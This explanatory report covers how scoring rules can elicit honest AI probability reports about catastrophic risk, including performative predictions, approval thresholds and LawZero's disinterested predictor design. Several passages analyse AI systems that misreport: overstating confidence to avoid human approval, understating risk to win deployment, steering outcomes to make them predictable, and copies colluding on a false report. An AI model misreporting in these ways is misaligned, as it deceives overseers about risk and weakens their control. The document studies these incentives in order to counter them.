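Training changes what a model reports. A model trained with the Brier score might report 70% because it uses that probability when it makes decisions, or because it has learned that "70%" scores well after questions of that type. The model could be well calibrated in either case. In one example from Puri and colleagues, the model writes in its reasoning that bronchitis is less likely than pneumonia, but then gives both 30% confidence.

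Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested whether models' stated probabilities fit their decisions on four medical tasks. They used GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Each model gave the probability that a patient had a condition. In a separate conversation with the same evidence, it chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The researchers could then compare both responses with the patient's true condition.

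The first test is whether the stated probability contains all the relevant information the model has. Suppose a model gives a probability of 30% for many patients, but diagnoses the condition in some of them and rules it out in others. If the patients it diagnoses have the condition more often than the others, its decisions contain information that its stated probabilities don't. All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test.

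The failures were mostly small. Adding the model's decision to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by 15% on average for Llama and by about 5% to 6% for each of the other three models. For two of those three, the reduction wasn't clearly different from zero. A failure also doesn't necessarily mean that the model was hiding something. If its answers vary randomly from one conversation to the next, the decision adds information because it acts as a second reading of the evidence.

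The second test is whether decisions move in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly moved the wrong way in one.

Yamin and colleagues prove that these two conditions are all that anyone can test from stated probabilities, decisions and outcomes without making assumptions about the model's preferences. A model that meets both behaves like some roughly rational decision-maker that holds the stated belief. It could still be deliberately misreporting its belief if it were sophisticated enough to make its decisions match the report. The study used models that are no longer among the newest, and it didn't examine whether training with a proper score brings reports and decisions closer together.

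### Questions without training data

A developer can train a model on thousands of questions about markets and elections and measure its calibration on thousands more. The training questions don't include catastrophes, so whether the model is also honest about those depends on how the training generalizes.

Calibration often gets worse on new material, as it did in the RLCR experiment, where the error was 0.21. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, found that it can also be poor on harder problems within a single subject. They calibrated a model that judges whether answers to mathematics problems are correct, then used its probabilities as the reward for training another model. On problems that the second model mostly failed, the judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28, but only 17% were correct.

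Adding questions about catastrophes to the training set could make matters worse. Suppose a developer includes 1,000 independent questions, each about an event with a probability of 0.001. There is a 37% chance that none happens. In that case, reporting zero minimizes the penalty on these questions, and a model that fits them well will learn to treat catastrophes as impossible.

A model that is honest about everything would earn the same rewards in training as a model that is honest only about questions someone will later check. A developer therefore can't tell from the scores which of the two they have trained, and more data of the same kind wouldn't solve this problem.

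### Paying a forecaster that dislikes risk

Training that maximizes average reward is risk-neutral by design, but a finished model motivated by payment might not be. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives an example based on the Brier score. An analyst thinks a project has a 75% chance of success and will receive $100 × [1 − (r − x)²], where r is the reported probability and x is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An honest report pays $93.75 if the project succeeds and $43.75 if it fails, or $81.25 on average. A report of 50% pays $75 either way, so a sufficiently risk-averse analyst would prefer it to the honest report.

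Milder risk aversion also distorts the report. Suppose the analyst has no other money and values a payment by its square root, so that $100 is worth only twice as much as $25. The analyst's best report is then about 69%. The relative distortion can be much greater for rare events. In the running example, where the probability of a loss of at least $10 billion is 0.5%, a forecaster with the same attitude to money would report about 2.3%, because an honest report would leave it with only about $1 if the disaster happened.

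If the regulator knows how the forecaster values money, it can choose payments whose value to the forecaster matches an ordinary proper score. For the square-root forecaster, it would square the bracketed term before multiplying by $100. The regulator seldom knows how a forecaster values money, but Kiefer's lottery for quantiles, described earlier, doesn't require that knowledge. Kiefer based the lottery on a method for probabilities that Karni published in 2009.

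Karni's method pays in chances of winning a fixed prize. The forecaster reports a probability r for an event, and a computer draws a random number ξ between 0 and 1. If ξ is below r, the forecaster wins the prize if the event happens. Otherwise it wins with probability ξ. A forecaster that believes the event has probability p should want to bet on the event when ξ is below p and to take the lottery when ξ is above p. Reporting r = p gives it the better option every time. Its overall chance of winning is

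rp + (1 − r²)/2 = ½ + p²/2 − (r − p)²/2.

A false report therefore reduces the chance of winning by half its squared error. The Brier score determines the chance of winning a fixed prize instead of an amount of money. As in the quantile lottery, the fixed prize keeps risk aversion from distorting the report. Kiefer shows that the regulator must actually run the lottery, because replacing a 5% chance of $100 with a certain $5 would let risk aversion distort the report again.

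The method doesn't make the incentive any stronger for rare events. In the running example, reporting 0 instead of 0.005 reduces the chance of winning by only 0.0000125.

Liu and Saona asked which rules with ordinary payments are proper for every level of risk aversion in the family they study. Apart from rules that ignore the report, and leaving aside reports of complete certainty, the only such rules pay a fixed amount if the outcome reported as more likely happens and a lower amount if it doesn't. These rules can reveal only whether an event is more likely than not, so they are useless for catastrophes, where the answer would be "no" whether the probability was 0.5% or one in a billion. Liu and Saona also cite a 2011 result by Lambert that extends the same limit to much broader classes of preferences and shows that lotteries over fixed prizes can elicit exact probabilities.

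If the regulator does know how risk-averse the forecaster is, it can choose from a wider range of rules. Liu and Saona look for the one that best rewards costly research when payments have an upper and a lower limit. With two possible outcomes, that rule treats all reports above the starting probability alike, and likewise all reports below it. If the regulator and forecaster both start at 0.5%, a forecaster that discovers a risk of 1% loses nothing by reporting 50%. Honesty is still a best answer but no longer the only one, so the rule that most encourages research does little to extract what the forecaster finds.

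All these remedies assume that the forecaster wants something. Yamin and colleagues consider it "hard to justify" assuming that a language model has a specific utility function, and difficult to offer a model a credible incentive in a simulation. Lotteries need a weaker assumption, that the model prefers a higher chance of winning the prize. But the model must also believe that the regulator will pay, and care about nothing else that its report affects.

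In one of their experiments, the researchers told the models that their probabilities would be scored by squared error. The probabilities GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 reported changed about as much as when the researchers simply repeated the original question, while Llama's changed considerably more. GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 might already have been giving their best estimates, or they might have ignored the incentive. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

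### When a report decides what the model may do

A model's report can also affect how much it is allowed to do. A coding agent, for example, might need approval for any change that it is less than 90% sure about. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, analyze a system that gains both from accurate confidence and from approval. If its chance of success is p and it reports r, its expected payoff under the Brier score, apart from a constant, is

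−w_C(r − p)² + w_A × (chance of approval at r) × (value of the task),

where w_C and w_A are the weights on calibration and autonomy.

If the task has a value of 1 and the chance of approval equals the report, the best report is p + w_A/(2w_C), as long as that doesn't exceed 1. When calibration has ten times the weight of autonomy, the system exaggerates its confidence by 5 percentage points. A regulator that knew both weights could subtract the exaggeration.

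A fixed threshold is harder to correct for. With the same weights and a 90% threshold, every system with a chance of success between about 58% and 90% does best by reporting exactly 90%, so the regulator can no longer distinguish between them. Yet Lovén and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a sharp threshold is the best approval rule for the overseer, so a regulator has good reasons to use one despite this problem.

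The trilemma concerns three goals: choosing the most useful action, reporting accurate confidence and acting without approval. If some tasks are too hard for the system to meet the threshold honestly, it can fully achieve any two of these goals but not all three. It can be useful and honest if it often asks permission, useful and independent if it exaggerates its confidence, or honest and independent if it chooses safer, less useful actions.

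The same conflict arises when a regulator makes deployment depend on a reported risk, except that the system now gains by understating the risk. Suppose the regulator allows deployment only if the reported probability of a loss of at least $10 billion is 0.001 or less. The system in the running example believes the probability is 0.005. Reporting 0.001 raises its expected Brier penalty by 0.004², or 0.000016. If deployment is worth 1 to the system, the regulator must weight the Brier score by more than 62,500 to keep the system honest. With the log score, a weight of about 250 is enough, but the regulator still has to know how much the system values deployment.

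The result doesn't depend on the system wanting autonomy. If a developer's training reward includes both terms, training can push the model towards the same exaggerated reports. Lovén and colleagues prove this for a broad class of reporting policies. In an experiment with 540 configurations, they generated several responses to each task and selected the one with the highest combined reward. The results supported all five of their hypotheses and replicated with two more families of open models. The experiment shows which reports such a reward selects, but it isn't evidence that today's deployed models exaggerate to gain autonomy.

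Checking the reports afterwards is a slow way to detect exaggeration, because the number of observations needed grows with the inverse square of the exaggeration's size. Detecting a 5-point exaggeration takes about four times as many observations as detecting a 10-point one.

Earlier research found another remedy for forecasts that influence decisions. The decision-maker sometimes chooses at random, so that every option has some chance of being picked, and adjusts the forecaster's scores to compensate. Lovén and colleagues explain that this remedy can't be used when the forecaster's stake comes from the task itself, because the regulator doesn't control the task's reward.

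They propose two solutions, binding commitments and separate roles, both of which give up full autonomy. With separate roles, one system does the work and another, which gains nothing from approval, reports the probability of success. The second system then has no reason to exaggerate, provided it has no stake in what happens after its report.

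## Forecasts that change the outcome and catastrophes that cannot be scored

Separating the forecaster from the decision, as Lovén and colleagues propose, removes the forecaster's stake in being approved. But a system that only tries to maximize its score can still have a reason to misreport if its forecast changes what happens. A warning about a bank can start a run on it, and a warning about an AI system can stop its deployment. After the worst catastrophes, there would also be nobody left to check the forecast or reward the forecaster.

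### How publishing a forecast can distort it

Researchers call a prediction performative if publishing it changes the probability of what it predicts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability of a run on a bank. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI reports r, the probability of a run becomes

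f(r) = r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9).

A fixed point is a report that is still correct after publication, so that f(r) = r. This example has three, at 10%, 60% and 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as their standard of honesty, because readers can rely on such a report when they make decisions. The Brier score doesn't lead the AI to report any of these three.

| Report | Probability of a run after publication | Expected Brier penalty |
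|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The AI does best by reporting 100%. That report exaggerates the danger by 5.4 percentage points and makes a run almost certain, whereas a report of 10% would have been accurate and left the bank fairly safe. The AI has this incentive even if it doesn't want the bank to fail, because a near-certain run is easier to predict.

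To see why fixed points lose, take the derivative of the expected penalty with respect to the report:

2(r − f(r)) + f′(r)(1 − 2r).

The first term is the usual incentive for honesty. The second appears because changing the report also changes the probability of a run. At a fixed point the first term is zero, but the second is zero only if r is one half or if a small change in the report has no effect on the outcome. Otherwise the AI can lower its expected penalty by moving away from the fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper score has this problem in some cases. They also show that if the outcome responds to the report in a smooth but random way, the best report is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside reports of complete certainty.

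The error depends on the forecaster's influence, meaning how far a one-point change in the report can move the actual probability. For a yes-or-no event under the Brier score, the error is at most the influence times the distance between the report and one half. If the influence is 0.2, the error can't exceed 10 percentage points. In simulations with five possible outcomes and randomly chosen influence, the average error was 0.10, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors. A quarter of the cases had an error above 0.138. Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that errors of more than 5% to 10% are common, though only in a toy setting.

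For rare events, a much smaller influence can erase the report. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, studies a case where the probability p drifts towards the forecast and becomes αr + (1 − α)p. As long as α is below one half, the best report under the Brier score is

p − α(1 − 2p)/(2 − 4α),

or zero if this is negative. With an influence α of 10%, a true probability of 10% becomes a report of 5%. In the running example, the probability of a loss of at least $10 billion is 0.005, and an influence of just 1% is enough to make zero the best report.

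Bank runs become more likely when people expect them, but a warning about AI would probably lead to precautions. Suppose a report of r lowers the probability of a disaster from 0.1 to 0.1 − r/10. The honest report, which matches the resulting probability, is about 9.1%. The report with the best expected score is 12.5%, which lowers the actual probability to 8.75%. The system exaggerates because the extra precautions make the disaster rarer and its absence easier to predict. A regulator therefore can't correct the report without knowing how people will respond to it.

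As a remedy, Chan suggests paying the forecaster a fixed amount and penalizing it if an audit finds that it misreported. The audit is more likely to find a misreport the further the report is from the truth. This works if the auditor can tell the true probability from a plausible false one. Chan acknowledges that this may be hard, and that it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

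### What a different score can fix

Oesterheld and colleagues show that if an event has only two outcomes and the regulator knows a limit L on the forecaster's influence, the regulator can make the error as small as it likes by using a score that makes the forecaster's stakes grow exponentially with the reported probability r. If the stakes grow in proportion to e^(Kr), the error is at most L/K.

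Guaranteeing an error below one percentage point with an influence of one half requires K to be 50. A small misreport then lowers the forecaster's expected score about 4,000 times as much near a probability of two thirds as near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every score with such a guarantee penalizes misreports far more at some probabilities than at others. They expect a model trained with such a score to predict poorly where the penalty is small.

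The forecaster still prefers some fixed points to others. It prefers the one with the highest or lowest probability, depending on which way the stakes grow. For a catastrophe, the regulator could at least choose the version that favors the lowest, which would lead to a report close to 10% in the bank example.

With more than two outcomes, no score gives this guarantee, and the smallest error that the regulator can guarantee grows with the forecaster's influence. This result applies to the running example, which has four possible losses. Adding up separate scores for several thresholds doesn't help, because the sum is itself a score for more than two outcomes.

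*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proposes scoring a forecast r by an estimate of the squared gap between r and f(r), the probability that the forecast brings about. Suppose two similar banks are exposed to the same forecast, and y₁ and y₂ record whether each suffers a run. If the two outcomes are independent, (r − y₁)(r − y₂) averages (r − f(r))². All three fixed points then have an expected penalty of zero, while a report of 100% has one of about 0.003, so the AI no longer gains by making a run easier to predict. But as with the variance, the method needs a second independent outcome, which a global catastrophe doesn't provide.

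Ordinary training may not create the incentive. If a developer repeatedly retrains a model on the outcomes of its earlier forecasts, the algorithm takes those outcomes as fixed inputs and doesn't calculate how a different report would have changed them. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, this process leads to a fixed point that depends on the model's initial forecast. In the bank example, a model that starts at 50% would drift down to 10%, and one that starts at 70% would drift up to 90%.

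*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways the incentive could return. A model might search through possible reports for the one with the best expected score. Developers or markets might keep whichever models have the best record, including those that made their own forecasts come true. A model trained only on past events might also learn to maximize its score and keep doing so once it can influence events.

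### Forecasts about actions that nobody takes

Sometimes no forecast can be correct because the forecast changes the outcome. In a simplified Covid-19 example from Boeken and colleagues, the government imposes social distancing if the reported probability of a large outbreak is above one half, and this prevents the outbreak. Otherwise the government does nothing and the outbreak happens.

The forecaster can avoid this by giving a separate probability for each action. It reports that an outbreak is certain without social distancing and impossible with it. Both statements are correct whatever the government does, because the forecast affects the outbreak only through the government's choice.

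But the government will see the result of only one action, so it can't score the forecast for the other. This gives the forecaster a new reason to lie. The regulator in the earlier example allows deployment only if the reported probability of a loss of at least $10 billion is 0.001 or less. If it applies a Brier penalty after deployment and no penalty otherwise, a system that believes the probability is 0.005 and cares only about its score can avoid any penalty by reporting 1. The regulator then cancels the deployment and never finds out that the report was false.

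Now suppose the regulator pays 1 minus the Brier penalty after deployment and nothing otherwise. The system does best by reporting 0.001, which gets it deployed and earns about 0.995 on average. Adding a constant to a score doesn't change the best report when the regulator can score every forecast, but here it determines whether the system raises a false alarm or gives false reassurance.

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that the problem is general. In an example of theirs that Hudson retells, a good outcome has a probability of 50% under action A and 25% under action B. If the expert reports this honestly, the decision-maker chooses A, and the expert's expected log penalty is 0.69. If the expert claims that A has only a 20% chance of success, the decision-maker chooses B, and the expected penalty falls to 0.56 because B's result is easier to predict. The expert therefore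 has an incentive to mislead the decision-maker into choosing the worse action.

Their theorem covers all symmetric scores, which treat every outcome alike. With a single expert, no such score lets a decision-maker always identify and take its preferred action. An asymmetric score could favor good outcomes, but the regulator would have to decide in advance how good or bad every outcome is.

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, show that making experts strictly honest about every action requires the decision-maker to take every action with some nonzero probability. The random choice mentioned in the previous section does this. For a catastrophic risk, the decision-maker would sometimes have to approve a deployment forecast to end in disaster.

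Chen and colleagues also consider asking a single expert only for a recommendation. If the decision-maker pays the expert in proportion to the value of the outcome, the expert has a reason to recommend the action with the highest expected value. The decision-maker doesn't have to choose actions at random, but learns only which action the expert believes is best, not the probabilities behind that belief. Boeken and colleagues show that adding a suitably scaled proper score to such a payment can make the forecasts correct too, provided that the forecasts affect the outcome only through the action. The regulator still has to put a value on every outcome.

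### Competing forecasters

Hudson proposes asking two or more AI systems for forecasts and paying each one its own score minus the average of the others' scores. If one system steers the decision-maker towards a more predictable action, its rivals' scores for that action also improve. The payments always add up to zero, so making the outcome more predictable doesn't help any system beat the others.

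The decision-maker must also commit to a way of combining the reports. In Hudson's main version, it believes the most favorable report about each action and then chooses the action that looks best. If both systems in the earlier example claim that action A has only a 20% chance of success, either one can switch to the honest 50%. The decision-maker then chooses A, and the honest system expects to outscore the other by 0.22. If one system overstates the chance that action B will succeed, the other can report B honestly and win in the same way.

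A set of reports is an equilibrium if no system gains by changing only its own report. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the action it prefers and every system reports honestly on that action. Among symmetric scores, only zero-sum ones can achieve this.

The theorem assumes that all the systems know the same true probabilities, want only to maximize their own payments, and reach an equilibrium. It also gives only a weak incentive for honesty about rejected actions, because honest reports about them never lower a system's payment, but neither do many false reports that leave the decision unchanged. A regulator interested in catastrophes would want accurate probabilities for exactly these actions, since it will usually reject the most dangerous ones. Hudson describes a rule that makes honesty strictly better for every action. If the reports disagree on any action,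 the rule chooses one of those actions. But if the systems make even slight errors, their reports will nearly always disagree, and the choice will have little to do with what the decision-maker wants.

Zero-sum payments offer no protection against systems that share a goal other than payment. Two copies of a model that share the goal of being deployed could give the same dishonest report of the risk. Each would be paid zero, the same as if both had reported honestly.

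Hudson tested the method in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, in which training fully accounted for how forecasts influenced the choice. Without the zero-sum payments, the models became more accurate about the actions taken but less accurate about actions in general, and the decision-maker's results soon stopped improving. With the payments, both kinds of accuracy rose, and the decision-maker's results kept improving for longer. The method also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned to manipulate.

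Another way to separate the score from the decision is to ask about something the regulator will observe whatever it decides. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring experts on observable proxies for the consequences of each action. For example, a regulator that runs a safety test on every system, approved or not, could ask forecasters to predict the results. The regulator can then always take the action that looks best. But the score rewards only the forecast of the test, and the regulator must still work out what the test implies about a catastrophe.

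### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wants to remove any incentive for a predictor to influence events. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory behind its design, called Scientist AI. The predictor learns from a fixed dataset to approximate the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach from the same data and a neutral starting point. The data present most text as evidence that someone made a claim, not that the claim is true. This is meant to teach the predictor to explain what people say without imitating their goals.

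The central requirement is that no training signal may depend on what happens when people use the predictor's forecasts. The predictor can still learn that forecasts affect the world and predict those effects. In the bank example, it could calculate that forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct once published. Separate software would then choose among them using explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lowest risk of harm. A guardrail in the software withholds an answer if publishing it would raise the predicted risk of a specified harm too much.

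The safety theorem concerns dangerous predictors, which would raise the risk of that harm above a chosen limit despite the guardrail. It states that

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

If randomly initialized predictors are sorted into groups with similar training errors, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C limits how much training can multiply this share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, for example, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

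The proof is short, and nearly all of the argument consists of reasons to expect C and R to be small. Bengio and colleagues argue that C should be small because no training signal points towards dangerous predictors, and that R should be small because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot gradually harms 100 users, which requires the guardrail to misjudge 100 messages to each. If the errors were independent and each had a probability of 1%, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

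Bengio and colleagues say that this number is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the argument is weakest on this point, because a neural network's errors are often related, and a single mistaken belief, such as that flattery is harmless, could produce all 10,000 errors at once. They reply that such broad errors would tend to put a predictor in a group with a higher training error. This helps only if the training questions expose the mistake and training continues until it is gone. They acknowledge that neither C nor R can be calculated directly in practice. Testing could show that a claimed value of R is too low, but it couldn't establish that the value is right.

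The theorem also doesn't cover honest mistakes. It measures danger by the probabilities the ideal reasoner would assign, and it further assumes that this reasoner would be safe behind the guardrail. If the data contain too little information about a new kind of catastrophe, even the ideal reasoner may badly misjudge it. Critics of the wider program also worry that selecting a system for accuracy could still produce hidden goals, and that the design may arrive too late to compete with the most capable models.

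*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) focuses on the choice among forecasts that would each come true if issued. In the bank example, whoever chooses between 10% and 90% largely decides whether the bank survives. LawZero's design leaves this choice to audited human judgment. Heitzig would replace that judgment with a fixed rule for reporting the smallest set of probabilities that stays correct even if readers act on only part of it.

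In simple cases, the set is a range from the probability that would hold without any forecast to the fixed point that a forecaster would reach by repeatedly correcting its answer. If the bank had a 20% chance of a run when the newspaper published nothing, the range would be 10% to 20%. This relies on a mild assumption about how readers respond to ranges. A score can't strictly reward honest ranges, as an earlier section explained, so Heitzig's rule would have to calculate the range from the predictor's estimates of what each possible answer would cause.

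### When nobody is left to pay

The calculations so far assume that a reward is worth the same whatever happens. After a catastrophe, money may buy very little, and after human extinction nobody will be there to pay it. Suppose that a reward is worth only a fraction w of its usual value after the catastrophe. This distorts the report in the same way as the outcome weights described earlier, with a weight of w on the catastrophe. Under any strictly proper score, a forecaster that gives the catastrophe a probability of p does best by reporting

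wp / (wp + 1 − p).

If w is 0.1, the best report for a belief of 10% is about 1.1%. For small probabilities, the best report is roughly w times the belief, so a belief of 0.1% becomes about 0.01%. If w is 0, the best report is zero for every belief below 100%.

As before, a regulator that knew the weight w could convert the report back, but an error in w can greatly change the result. If the regulator assumed w was 0.2 when it was actually 0.1, it would convert the 1.1% report into 5.3% instead of 10%. The lottery that corrects for risk aversion leads to the same distorted report, because its prize loses value too.

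A possible remedy is to pay the forecaster before the catastrophe could happen. Suppose it reports r, receives 2r − r² now, and has to repay 2r later if the catastrophe doesn't happen. Its expected gain is

2r − r² − 2r(1 − p) = 2pr − r²,

which is highest when r equals p. With stakes of $1,000, a forecaster that reports 10% receives $190 now and repays $200 if the world survives. It needs no payment after the catastrophe.

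Because the payment is also a loan, the report depends partly on how much the forecaster discounts future money. If the forecaster values a dollar next year at 95 cents today, a belief of 1% leads to a report of about 6%. The regulator can charge interest to compensate, but an error of one percentage point in the rate shifts the report by about one percentage point, which is ten times the probability of the $100 billion loss in the running example. The remedy also assumes that the forecaster has a use for money now and will repay it.

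The economist Bryan Caplan and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made a bet of this kind in 2017. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI has ended the world by 2030. If you ignore interest, Yudkowsky should accept only if he thinks the probability that this will happen is above 50%. If he could earn 5% a year after inflation, the threshold falls to about 6%.

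Whether this applies to an AI system depends on where its incentive comes from. The formula describes a finished model that cares about future rewards and expects them to lose value. It doesn't describe training on past or simulated disasters, where the algorithm updates the model after every outcome and can give disasters full weight, whether or not the model values anything. LawZero's predictor also avoids this distortion because it learns from a fixed set of data.

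Training on live questions is different, because a catastrophe could stop the training before the algorithm makes the update. If catastrophes stopped it nine times out of ten, the average update would push the model towards the same reports as a w of 0.1. Human extinction would always stop it, so every resolved question about extinction has the answer "no", and a model trained on such questions will learn to report zero, however large the risk was.

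### Scoring something other than the catastrophe

Because nobody can score a forecast of extinction, Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed an alternative in 2021 called reciprocal scoring. Each forecaster predicts the median forecast of another group and earns more the closer the prediction is. The researchers hope that if both groups are skilled and try hard, the truth will be the most natural answer for them to agree on.

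The score itself elicits a forecaster's belief about what the other group will say. If a forecaster thinks the risk is 10% but expects the other group to say 1%, its best report is 1%. If each group expects the other to say 1%, both can keep reporting 1% even if nobody believes it.

The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, gave their own estimates, tried to persuade one another, and predicted the others' estimates. The table shows the median estimates for the period up to 2100. A catastrophe means the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years.

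| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

These forecasts are more than four years old, but they show the limit of the method. Months of argument barely narrowed the gap between the two groups. A superforecaster who knew that the AI experts' median was 3% could predict it exactly and still believe the risk was 0.38%. The reward for that prediction gave her no reason to reveal her own lower estimate, and nothing in the tournament could show which group was right.

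The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec of MIT published in 2004, comes closer to eliciting a person's own opinion. Each respondent answers a question and predicts how many others will give each answer. Respondents earn a bonus if their answer is more common than people predicted. Suppose that 40% of experts say an AI catastrophe is more likely than 1%, but the typical prediction was 25%. Those experts each get a bonus of ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47, and the rest get ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22.

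People have an incentive to answer honestly because they take their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who believes the risk is high will expect that view to be more common than other people realize, and so expects a bonus for stating it. The argument requires many respondents who start from the same background beliefs, learn different things and expect the others to be honest. A thousand copies of one AI model wouldn't meet these conditions, since they all know the same things and could coordinate on a false answer.

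In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Cristian Trout proposed using the truth serum to price government insurance for AI developers against catastrophes too large for private insurers. The government would survey experts, including the developers, reward them for honest answers, and use their risk estimates to set the developers' fees. A low estimate would reduce a developer's fees, so the reward for honesty would have to outweigh those savings. Even then, the survey would elicit only what the experts believe, and they would earn the same rewards if they were all wrong.

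The remaining option is to ask about nearer events that would change the long-run estimate. Suppose an AI system estimates a 20% chance that, within two years, testers will find a model copying itself to outside computers without permission. It would put the probability of a later catastrophe at 4% if they do and 0.25% if they don't. Its overall estimate is 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 0.25% = 1%.

The regulator can elicit the 20% with a Brier score, calculated in two years. It can't score the 4% or the 0.25%, because these are still forecasts of the catastrophe. If the system reported them as 0.5% and 0.1%, its overall estimate would fall to 0.18% without changing its score. The regulator could also ask what a panel of experts will estimate in two years. The answer can be checked, but it reveals the system's own view of the risk only if the system expects the panel to be right on average.

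The 2022 tournament included shorter-term questions of this sort. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. A score can reward the experts for being less wrong about AI's progress in mathematics, but it can't test their belief that faster progress makes extinction more likely.

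## What to ask for in a report on catastrophic risk

A regulator that wants to reward honest answers has to start with questions where a score can do that. The table sorts the statistics from the earlier sections by whether a score can reward honest reports of them.

| Statistic | Can a score elicit it alone? | What the system must report with it | What it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold probability | Yes | Nothing | How far losses go past the threshold |
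| Quantile | Yes | Nothing | The size of every loss beyond it |
| Average loss beyond a fixed threshold | Yes, if the system thinks such a loss is possible | Nothing, though it means little without the threshold probability | How likely such losses are |
| Expected shortfall | No | The quantile at the same level | Whether it comes from many large losses or a few enormous ones |
| Variance | No | The mean | How likely a loss of any given size is |
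| Worst case | No | No finite list of well-behaved reports is enough | How likely it is |
| Tail index | No | No finite list of well-behaved reports is enough | How likely a loss of any given size is |

### A completed report

A workable form uses the first four rows. Before anyone fills it in, the regulator has to set the thresholds and the period, and decide what counts as a loss and who will add up the losses. The system in the running example would then answer like this.

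| Question | Honest answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a loss of at least $1 billion | 2% | Brier or log |
| Probability of a loss of at least $10 billion | 0.5% | Brier or log |
| Probability of a loss of at least $100 billion | 0.1% | Brier or log |
| 99% quantile, and expected shortfall for the worst 1% | $1 billion and $14.5 billion | Joint score |
| Average loss if the loss reaches $10 billion | $28 billion | Squared error, charged only if the loss reaches $10 billion |

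The regulator can add these scores together, but it should rescale them first. If losses are measured in billions of dollars, a $10 billion error in the last answer raises the expected penalty by 0.5, while reporting the 0.1% probability as zero raises it by only 0.000001. A system trained on the unscaled sum might learn the severity well but barely learn the probabilities.

The answers also constrain one another. Losses of at least $10 billion contribute 0.005 × $28 billion = $0.14 billion to the expected loss, and they make up half of the worst 1% of cases. The other half consists of losses between the quantile, $1 billion, and $10 billion, so it contributes between $0.005 billion and $0.05 billion. Adding the two halves and dividing by 0.01 gives an expected shortfall between $14.5 billion and $19 billion. The reported $14.5 billion is at the bottom of this range, and any figure outside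 it would contradict the other answers.

The average of $28 billion is also the lowest that the system's own probabilities allow. They imply that a fifth of the losses that reach $10 billion also reach $100 billion, so the average can't be lower than 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 10 = 28. A developer that reported an average of $15 billion with these probabilities would have made a mistake or changed one number without changing the rest.

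These checks can't catch a consistent lie. If the system divided all its probabilities of loss by ten, it would report 0.2%, 0.05% and 0.01%, a quantile of zero, an expected shortfall of $1.55 billion and the same average of $28 billion. This report would pass every check. Only the scores give the system a reason not to do this.

The form needs both probabilities and severities. If the largest loss were $10 trillion instead of $100 billion, the only signs on the form would be a much higher expected shortfall and an average of $2,008 billion for losses beyond $10 billion. A regulator that saw those figures would know to add thresholds at $1 trillion and $10 trillion.

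### Answers that don't belong on the form

Developers may also offer an "expected loss in the worst cases", which is ambiguous unless they specify the share of cases it covers. In the running example, it is $7.75 billion for the worst 2%, $14.5 billion for the worst 1% and $100 billion for the worst 0.1%. Even when the share is fixed, the figure needs to be reported with the corresponding quantile.

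If a "range of uncertainty" means the interval between two quantiles, a score can reward the system for reporting it truthfully. But in the running example, the usual 90% range, from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile, runs from zero to zero because the system is 98% sure that there will be no loss. If the range means a standard deviation, the regulator must ask for the mean as well. If it means a range of probabilities, such as "between 0.1% and 1%", no strictly proper score exists for it.

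The developer has almost no incentive to report the worst case accurately, since leaving out a one-in-a-million loss of $10 trillion raised the expected CRPS by only $10. The regulator should instead ask for the probability of reaching some very high threshold. It can still read all these answers as explanation, but not as numbers that the developer had a reason to get right.

### How an expert panel asked in 2026

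The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, is a three-year survey. Its ninth wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about catastrophic risk. Most of the questions, as presented in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, call for answers that a score could reward.

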